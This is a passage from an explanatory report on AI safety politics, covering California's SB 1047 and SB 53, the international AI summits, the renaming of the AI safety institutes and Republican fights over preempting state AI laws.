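| Technology figures who had endorsed Trump | Elon Musk | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz |
| Leading AI researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li |
| AI safety advocates | Center for AI Safety | |
| Campaigners on algorithmic bias | Encode Justice | |
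| Start-up investors | | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| Large AI developers | | OpenAI, Meta, Google |
| Organized labour | SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | |

Party was a poor guide to which side the people in this table took. Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, took the same side as two investors who had endorsed Donald Trump that July. Musk had endorsed Trump the same week they did, but on 26 August he wrote that California should probably pass the bill. His own AI company, xAI, would have had to comply with it.

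Community membership is a much better guide than party to who supported the bill. Organizations working on AI safety were for it, and the prominent investors and large developers were against it. But investors had money at stake as well as an identity, and a fund that expected regulation to hurt its start-ups would have opposed the bill whatever it thought of effective altruism. The split among researchers is more informative because they had similar expertise. Hinton and Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, supported the bill. Li, who built the image collection that helped make the field's breakthrough possible, opposed it. Supporters pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up, but Bengio answered her arguments in public without bringing up her investors.

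Some AI company staff also disagreed with their employers about the bill. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged Newsom to sign it.

Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm both sponsored SB 1047. Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk-scoring algorithms. That campaign belongs to the tradition of the AI ethics researchers, who in Washington were accusing the AI safety community of distracting Congress. Encode Justice's sponsorship therefore complicates the view that effective altruists were behind the bill.

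Anthropic was neither a clear supporter nor a clear opponent of the bill. On 23 July the company told legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed rules beforehand, and it wanted the Frontier Model Division removed from the bill. Wiener accepted several of its requests, but not all. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. The letter was milder than an endorsement, though many news reports treated it as one, and Anthropic never formally asked Newsom to sign.

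Anthropic spent July trying to have the bill's main enforcement powers removed. This is evidence against a claim that critics of effective altruism had often made, that the movement wrote rules to suit Anthropic. The company did get changes that it wanted, but so did every other developer the bill covered, and they all had the same reason to want a weaker law.

### The effective altruist label in the campaign

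Some of the bill's opponents had publicly identified as accelerationists before Wiener introduced it. By the end of 2023, Andreessen and Garry Tan, the chief executive of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" (effective accelerationism) to their names on X. Y Combinator then organized start-up founders against the bill. The founders' June 2024 letter to legislators made a business case rather than an accelerationist one, focusing on liability, open-source software and the cost of compliance.

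People were much less restrained online. In June Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the regulation on a fear of extinction pushed by "delusional think-tanks". He did not name effective altruism, but anyone who had followed the arguments of 2023 knew he meant it.

The most damaging attack came in July from Pirate Wires, a technology news site whose founder works for the venture firm Founders Fund. It reported that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, which was sponsoring the bill, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Hendrycks stood to gain from the bill because it would require developers to test their models and hire auditors, and it was fair to report this. Open Philanthropy had also funded the center, so critics could now accuse him of both ideology and profiteering.

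Hendrycks replied within days that he would give up his shares in Gray Swan and advise the company without pay. That ended a real but small conflict of interest. He challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to show that their own motives were as pure. Investors with billions of dollars in AI companies still had a much larger conflict. We can't judge from these conflicts whether outside audits are a good idea.

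Wiener mostly defended the bill's text rather than arguing about effective altruism. He called it a "commonsense measure" that would hold large AI companies to commitments they had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. He had some reason to say this, since leading developers had promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would test their models before release. In an open letter to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator on 1 July, he objected to the claim that the bill would send developers to prison for failing to foresee how others might misuse their models. The bill's perjury clause would have punished people who knowingly lied to the state. His critics answered that the clause would still frighten start-up founders, and he removed it in August.

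Elected politicians used the label much less in their writing. Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told Wiener on 7 August that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The AI ethics researchers had made the same complaint about effective altruists in Washington, but Lofgren did not mention the movement. On 15 August she, Khanna and six other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They argued that the science of testing AI models was too young to write into law and that the bill would harm open-source development. The next day Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li.

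Wiener was widely expected to run for Pelosi's seat when she retired, and he declared his candidacy in October 2025. That expectation may have made her more willing to criticize him in public, but it would not explain why eight of her colleagues wrote to Newsom the day before her statement.

### Did the label affect the veto?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but his veto message shows little sign that he doubted the danger was real. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. If the label influenced him, it may instead have made him keep his distance from people who said the danger was real.

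Governor Newsom's main objection was that the bill's thresholds covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a company used its model somewhere risky. A chatbot writing birthday cards and a system helping to run a power station would face the same rules if they used the same large model.

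That last point matches the position of many technology companies, which had been saying that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. Supporters replied that a model that can help somebody build a weapon is dangerous whatever use its developer intended. The complaint about small models is stranger, because Wiener had exempted them largely to satisfy start-ups and their investors. A bill that met Newsom's objection would have covered many more companies, and Y Combinator would have strongly opposed it.

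Newsom rejected the opponents' argument that frontier AI regulation should be left to the federal government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had made that argument on 21 August, adding that a state law might drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving California would not exempt a company. Newsom agreed with Wiener on jurisdiction and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He did not mention effective altruism or open-source software, which had been one of the opponents' main themes.

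Governors do not always give their real reasons in veto messages. Newsom had been a little franker on 17 September, when he told a technology conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Like Lofgren, he also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones. Andreessen Horowitz had hired the lobbying firm of Jason Kinney, an old friend and adviser of Newsom's. The lobbying explains the veto more simply than the label does. Many of the state's richest companies and several of its best-known Democrats had asked for a veto, and a governor with national ambitions had reason to listen to them.

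Public opinion would not have forced his hand. The campaigns produced very different polls:

| Who paid | What respondents heard or were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | Whether companies should have to test AI models for safety risks | 77% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation | A description of the bill's safety tests and of liability for catastrophic harm | 59% for, 20% against in July; 70% for, 13% against in late August |
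| California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | That the bill would create a new state agency, could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars, and might drive jobs away | 28% for, 46% against |

The Chamber's question was the worst of these. It described fines on "small startup companies", which spent nowhere near $100 million on training a model, and included no argument for the bill. The Center for AI Safety's question was fairer, but it was about a general idea and left out the costs, and few people will oppose testing dangerous products if testing is free. Most voters had probably not heard of the bill, so their answers depended heavily on the pollsters' descriptions. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety testing, but none included a question about effective altruism, so they can't show whether the label put anyone off.

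People used the label "doomer" widely online in the summer before the legislature passed the bill, yet three-quarters of the Assembly's Democrats voted for it, which is fairly good evidence that the label did not frighten most of them. It may still have hurt the bill indirectly. Investors who believed that a hostile movement was attacking their industry presumably lobbied Newsom harder. Some politicians who privately liked the bill may also have stayed quiet to avoid being associated with "doomers", but we would need to know what they said in private to test that. The 14 Assembly Democrats who were present and did not support the bill had plenty of other possible reasons.

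Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The legislature never tried, and it had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years.

### SB 53

On the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li, one of its best-known critics, and other experts would help him develop rules for AI. He still agreed with the bill's author about the danger. Li's group published its final report in June 2025. The report took the possibility of catastrophic harm seriously and recommended that frontier developers disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

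Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January. At first it mainly protected whistleblowers and revived the plan for a public computing cluster. In July, after the report came out, he added requirements for frontier developers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who faced the main duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million |
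| Safety plan | Write it, publish it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write it, publish it and follow it |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
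| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute for a first harmful violation and 30% for later ones, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires companies to tell the public and the state what they are doing. A developer can write a modest safety plan, follow it and comply with the law, even if its model later contributes to a disaster. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued, arguing that the plan was not good enough. SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models and its identity checks on customers who rented large amounts of computing power. An earlier draft of SB 53 kept outside audits, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

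Several of the companies were more favorable to SB 53 than they had been to SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, without the reservations it had expressed about SB 1047. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 1047, never endorsed SB 53, but said after the signing that it was pleased with the law's approach to coordinating with federal rules. Meta called the law a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that SB 53 made some allowance for start-ups but still objected to states regulating how companies develop AI.

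Newsom and the companies seem to have changed their positions because the bill changed. Most of the duties left in SB 53 were things that large developers already did voluntarily or would have to do under European law, so the bill added little burden. There is no sign that OpenAI or Meta had become more worried about catastrophe since 2024, or less hostile to effective altruists. They had objected to a burdensome policy, and they tolerated Wiener's new bill when it asked for much less. If they had been fighting a movement, they would have found it harder to accept a second bill on the same subject from the same senator.

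The sponsors also changed a little. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action had both sponsored SB 1047, and they sponsored SB 53 with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the organization critics had most often tied to effective altruism, was no longer a sponsor, though Wiener did not say the change was made for that reason.

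Opponents of SB 53 used the label less than opponents of SB 1047 had and talked more about the burden of different rules in 50 states, an argument that also supported attempts in Congress to override state AI laws. But they were still interested in who was paying the bill's supporters. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Musk, and Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the company's plan to restructure. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, and it asked for Calvin's private messages about SB 53. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and refused to hand over the messages.

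## The Paris summit of 2025 and the official retreat from the word "safety"

Few of the California Democrats who fought over how to make AI developers prevent catastrophes objected to the word "safety", but Republicans in Washington were starting to. By June 2025 the American and British governments had both removed the word from the names of the institutes that tested advanced AI models for them, though neither had clearly stopped worrying about catastrophe.

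### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Joe Biden's Democratic administration and China both attended. All 28 countries represented and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

The governments that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration agreed that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and thought the harm could come from misuse or from a failure to keep a model aligned with human intent. Alignment researchers had been trying for years to get governments to take the second possibility seriously. No government promised to pass any particular law,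 and the text referred to a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which made it easier to sign.

The declaration also covered fairness, bias, privacy and disinformation, so "AI safety" had a broad meaning from the start. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, broadened it further in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm throws him off his health plan. This presumably pleased AI ethics researchers, who had accused politicians of neglecting present harms. But this broader meaning also gave anyone who disliked Democratic policy on discrimination a reason to dislike AI safety.

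### The Republican turn against Biden's order

Trump's early objection to Biden's executive order on AI was partly about censorship. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024).

The Republican Party (2024) put the first of these promises in its platform the following July. In a two-sentence passage on AI, placed between passages on cryptocurrency and space, the party promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. It took no position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or whether anyone should test for that risk.

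Biden had made this easier by putting several policies into one order. It covered the reporting of safety tests, and it also led to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, as Defense One (2024) reported. A new president could have kept the test reporting and cancelled the rest, but Trump had promised to repeal the whole order, so he had little reason to decide which parts to keep.

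The word "safety" also reminded conservatives of an older dispute with social media companies. These companies call the departments that remove posts "trust and safety" teams, and conservatives had complained for years that the teams were silencing them. AI developers use similar training methods to make a chatbot refuse to help with weapons and to keep it from producing offensive material. In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers when users asked for historical pictures, and Google suspended its ability to generate images of people. Conservatives who saw those pictures could easily see AI safety as another form of content moderation.

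Critics called the result "woke AI". Fortune (2025) linked Trump's policy to warnings about woke AI from his adviser Elon Musk. But Musk had also supported SB 1047 five months before Trump took office. He evidently saw no conflict between fearing woke AI and fearing catastrophe, so a Republican could hold both concerns.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with 77 other Biden-era actions. Three days later he signed his own AI order, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. Its goals were economic competitiveness, national security and "human flourishing", a phrase from the platform. Eric Gastfriend, who ran the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune that the new order was a placeholder until the administration had a full strategy,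 and that agencies had already frozen their work on Biden's policies. The revocation changed policy as well as vocabulary, because developers no longer had to report their safety tests to the federal government.

### Vance's speech

France and India hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. He used the word "safety" five times in the speech, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) reproduces in full.

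JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Journal, took this as a dig at Kamala Harris. Later he said that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

Vance used "safety" twice more in a passage about large companies. He said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Marc Andreessen and Deborah Raji had both made this argument in 2023, and Vance had made it himself at a Senate hearing in July 2024, a few days before Trump chose him as his running mate. In Paris he also promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech", borrowing "little tech" as a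 name for start-ups that Andreessen's firm had popularized. The argument about incumbents was rather out of date by then, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had spent the previous summer opposing California's safety bill.

Vance complained about two EU laws. He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, cost small firms so much that some blocked European users. Neither law is about catastrophic risk. The EU had also passed an AI Act with special duties for developers of the most capable models, but Vance did not mention it by name.

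He spent longer on censorship. He said that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from stopping adults from reading an opinion the government considered misinformation. He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as Black and promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias.

Vance also said that AI would never replace people and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers had missed the point. He promised workers higher wages and a say in major policy decisions. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* points out that the declaration his government refused to sign contained similar commitments on jobs.

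He acknowledged that AI could be dangerous, comparing it to the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, which he had held the day before. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty in the right ones. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that threatened "all of our people". Near the end he used the word "safety" for the last time, saying that not all concerns about it "go out the window, but focus matters".

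The dangers Vance described in the speech all depend on who holds the technology. He did not discuss an AI system that nobody controls, so we can't tell from the speech what he believed about one. That May, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies lose control of their AI systems within a few years. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he did not know, because China might not pause too. He seems to have taken loss of control fairly seriously but doubted that a pause would work.

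### The declaration and the two refusals

In Paris, governments signed the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Its priorities include wider access to AI in poorer countries, trustworthy systems, less market concentration, good jobs and environmental sustainability (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Nine countries also founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

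One short paragraph, on "Trust and Safety", commends the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The word "catastrophic" does not appear anywhere in the statement, and the only risk it names is to "information integrity", which usually means misinformation. The statement would have offered almost nothing to a government worried about losing control of AI, and its mention of information integrity would have given a new reason to refuse to an administration that regarded action against misinformation as censorship.

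Canada's copy of the Paris statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The first list, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), also included international bodies, a few campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, 22 signed in Paris, including China. The United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye did not.

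The American government did not explain why it refused to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. Many reports inferred the reason from Vance's speech, although he did not discuss its wording. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a report in the London *Times*, attributed the refusal to the words "inclusive and sustainable". This is believable, since Trump had just ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and begun to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement.

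The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Twycross (2025), a minister writing to a member of the House of Lords, gave almost the same explanation that July. Taken at face value, this means Britain declined to sign because the declaration did too little about serious dangers, while the Americans apparently disliked what it contained.

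Some of the people most worried about catastrophe took a similar view to the British government. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Refusing to sign was therefore poor evidence that a government had stopped caring about catastrophic risk.

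Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, doubted the British explanation. He told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal to sign for a different reason, its worry about balancing environmental promises against the industry's need for energy.

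### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States had both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. Britain's grew out of Sunak's Frontier AI Taskforce, and the American one was part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Peter Kyle, the Labour technology secretary, renamed the British institute three days after Vance's speech. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American one in June and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

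| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Announced | 14 February 2025 | 3 June 2025 |
| What it would stop doing | Work on bias and freedom of speech | Work on "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" with outside researchers, terms that *Wired* found missing from their new instructions in March |
| What continued | Testing whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks; research on loss of control | Voluntary testing agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks |
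| What was new | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessing rival countries' AI systems; opposing foreign rules that burden American companies |

Kyle gave up little, because the British institute had always concentrated on frontier models. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. Few government programmes address the concerns of the people called "doomers" more directly.

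Republicans in the United States made their objections clearer the same month. Trump's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. It also recommended testing whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with making weapons of mass destruction, and funding research on how to control AI systems. The day the plan came out, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that required agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models.

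By then, Trump's officials had separated the policies that Biden had combined, and they kept several of those that dealt with catastrophic risk, but in a weaker form. The American centre could test a company's model only if the company agreed, and the director of the old institute had left before the Paris summit.

### Why the word fell out of favour

The change of party in Washington explains the repeal and the American renaming well. Trump promised the repeal 13 months before he took office, and his officials justified both decisions in the language of his campaign. But the change of party can't explain why so little of the Paris summit was about safety, because the French had renamed the event the "AI Action Summit" before Americans voted in November 2024.

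France had its own reasons. In November 2023, weeks after endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, its government joined Germany and Italy in asking for lighter EU rules on general-purpose models, which French start-ups such as Mistral were building. In the AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organizers of the Paris summit said they wanted to shift discussion of AI "from science fiction to reality". At the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment and advertised French nuclear power for data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) contrasts this slogan with the Republican "drill, baby, drill". Macron still defended regulation as necessary for public trust. If Harris had won the election, the Paris declaration would probably have contained just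 as little about catastrophe, though she might well have signed it.

Competition with China was on many people's minds in Paris. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful free model in January, and shares in the American chip maker Nvidia fell by 17% (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). But Biden had competed with China too, restricting its access to advanced chips from 2022, and Harris told the 2024 Democratic convention that America, not China, must win the century, according to GZERO Media. Their administration still signed a declaration on catastrophic harm alongside China. Rivalry does not by itself make a government drop the subject of safety, but it helps explain which work the Trump administration kept, since tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons are useful to anyone preparing for a hostile power.

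People may also have tired of hearing about extinction. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) quotes Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, who wrote that the summit had "sidelined" AI doomers in favour of a more optimistic vision. Roose was describing the mood of a conference, which is weak evidence of what ministers thought. Scientists had not lost interest, since a panel led by Yoshua Bengio, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, published a long report on the risks of advanced AI two weeks before the summit. If governments had grown bored with the danger itself, they would probably have closed the institutes instead of renaming them, so fatigue may only have made it easier to drop the word "safety".

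Britain is the best test of these explanations because its government had changed party in the opposite direction. Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, after a manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. If the left were more concerned about catastrophic AI risk than the right, Labour should have been keener on AI safety than Sunak's government. Instead it declined to sign in Paris, dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and had not published a bill a year after the election. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that many people saw the refusal in Paris as a reversal.

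Labour's wish for economic growth partly explains this. In January 2025 it announced an AI plan that included "growth zones" for data centres. Matt Clifford, the investor who wrote the plan, had helped Sunak organize the Bletchley summit, so the new policy came from one of the old advisers rather than from a rival community that had pushed them out.

American pressure may account for more. The Guardian reported that Downing Street denied following Washington, and that Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position". A Labour MP told the same newspaper that Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US". When Kyle renamed the institute that week, he took care to say that it would not deal with freedom of speech, one of Vance's main complaints. The timing is suggestive, but nobody has produced evidence of a request from Washington. Kyle may simply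 have wanted to keep the institute out of a quarrel that had little to do with its work.

Neither explanation requires Labour ministers to have changed their minds about the danger. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross still promised AI legislation and called security vital to AI's future. British politicians of both main parties ended up with a similar policy of testing the most capable models, encouraging investment and putting off binding rules. The issue did not divide Britain's parties as it had divided those in Washington, where a new president could cancel the reporting of safety tests as part of a campaign against the left.

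The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 continued the move away from safety as the main subject. India called it the "AI Impact Summit" and organized it around "people, planet and progress", with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes. Like France, India used its position as host to promote its own interests, above all access to AI for developing countries. The United States endorsed the closing declaration this time, although Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

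## Republicans against Republicans: preemption and state AI safety bills

In May 2025, three months after Vance's speech in Paris, House Republicans tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. This was an attempt at preemption, in which federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same subject. Many AI companies and investors wanted the ban, as did the Trump administration. Other Republicans helped defeat it for several reasons, and fear of catastrophe was one of the less common ones.

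### The ten-year freeze

The House Energy and Commerce Committee put the freeze in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main package of tax and spending measures. The provision barred states from enforcing existing or future laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term that covers software for tasks like screening job applicants. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. It set no federal rules to replace the state laws it suspended.

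The House passed the package by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. Twelve days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known the freeze was in the bill and would have voted no if she had, which would have been enough to defeat it.

Senate Republicans planned to pass the package with a simple majority, which Senate rules allow only for provisions that affect the budget. Ted Cruz therefore made the freeze a condition for states to receive federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected, partly because her state had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the freeze to five years and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. But the exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate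 burden" on AI, and a company could have claimed that almost any law did. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day.

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The margin overstates Republican opposition to the freeze. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans to win, and once the freeze was certain to fail, the other Republicans had little reason to go on record in favour of it. The vote shows that almost no senator wanted to defend a freeze with nothing to replace it, but it is poor evidence of how senators would vote on preemption combined with federal safety rules.

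Republican leaders tried again in November, using the annual defence bill. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, dates the first reports of the plan to 17 November, and Trump endorsed it the next day. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. That attempt failed too, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to "look for other places" for the preemption language, The New Republic reported in *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*.

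Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order put pressure on states indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado legislators had already delayed the law once because they wanted to rewrite it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

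### Why some Republicans objected

The governors and attorneys general mostly argued from federalism, the principle that states should govern themselves wherever the Constitution lets them. A governor can take this position without having any opinion about AI. In June 2025, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the freeze. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, organized the effort. Forty attorneys general from both parties had sent a similar letter in May. Representative Kat Cammack of Florida, a Republican on the other side, said that companies could not survive under 50 different state frameworks, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

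Blackburn's main concern was children, along with Tennessee's musicians. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told NPR, in a report WYSO republished, that "red states in particular" had been holding technology companies to account while Congress did nothing. Blackburn later published her own, more narrowly preemptive draft of a federal AI law, which Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) discusses. Her objection is easier to satisfy than the federalist one, because a federal law that protected children well enough might win her support, while a governor who objected on principle would still oppose it.

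Other dissenters worried about jobs. Josh Hawley wants large companies to report how many workers they replace with AI. He would also ban driverless vehicles to protect truck drivers, according to Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, regularly warned listeners of his *War Room* programme about unemployment caused by AI.

Catastrophic risk came up less often. Greene objected on states' rights grounds, but she also argued that it was dangerous to keep states from regulating AI when nobody knew what it would be able to do in ten years. She could make this argument without estimating how likely a disaster was. Hawley went further and introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, to require federal evaluation of frontier models before release. Conventional Republicans such as Tom Cotton of Arkansas and James Lankford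 of Oklahoma co-sponsored his separate bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors.

The libertarian writers at Reason, who oppose nearly all of these proposals, find that Republican AI bills in Congress tend to regulate how companies develop and release models, while Democratic bills tend to punish people who misuse them. The pattern depends heavily on Hawley, who wrote most of the Republican bills they discuss. Still, contrary to the usual picture of the parties, someone who knew only these bills would probably think Republicans were more willing than Democrats to restrict AI developers.

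### The National Conservatism conference

Speakers made some of the religious and cultural arguments at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people registered, including Trump administration staff. Vance had helped make his name with speeches at earlier National Conservatism conferences. Hawley spoke about AI and unemployment, and other speakers covered censorship and transhumanism, the movement to enhance or surpass the human body with technology.

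Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, gave the most direct speech on catastrophe. He said superintelligence would ruin human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of his time on the last four because, he said, many listeners found extinction too speculative. He predicted that even if humanity survived, machines would take every job, including any new ones that economic growth created, and families would depend on welfare paid for by AI companies. He also said AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate and said their developers were building a false god.

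Miller wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. He expected the objection that China would build it if America did not, and answered that neither country would control such a system, so winning the race would be worthless. Alignment researchers have made this argument for years. It depends on the premise that nobody could control the system, so a national-security hawk who thinks America could control one has good reason to keep racing.

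Effective altruists usually argue very differently, often in terms of how many future lives are at stake. But Miller was not an outsider to their community. He wrote to effective altruists afterwards to explain how he had built the speech around what conservatives already valued, and he urged them to seek more allies on the right. One reader thought it was manipulative to condemn atheism and genetic engineering if he did not really oppose them. Miller answered that he was now an agnostic and had no objection to modest genetic selection, but that he did oppose replacing humanity with machines. He had also kept some of the old vocabulary, including "p(doom)", online shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

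Miller's speech could have divided the parties over AI in an unusual way. He described AI developers as secular, globalist and left-wing, and called them "our political enemies". If conservatives came to believe this, opposing AI companies would become a mark of loyalty to the right, and Democrats might feel awkward about joining in. We don't know how many people in the audience he persuaded. The speech at least shows that a conservative could present the danger to other conservatives without asking them to join, or even like, the communities that first wrote about it.

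### Utah's HB 286

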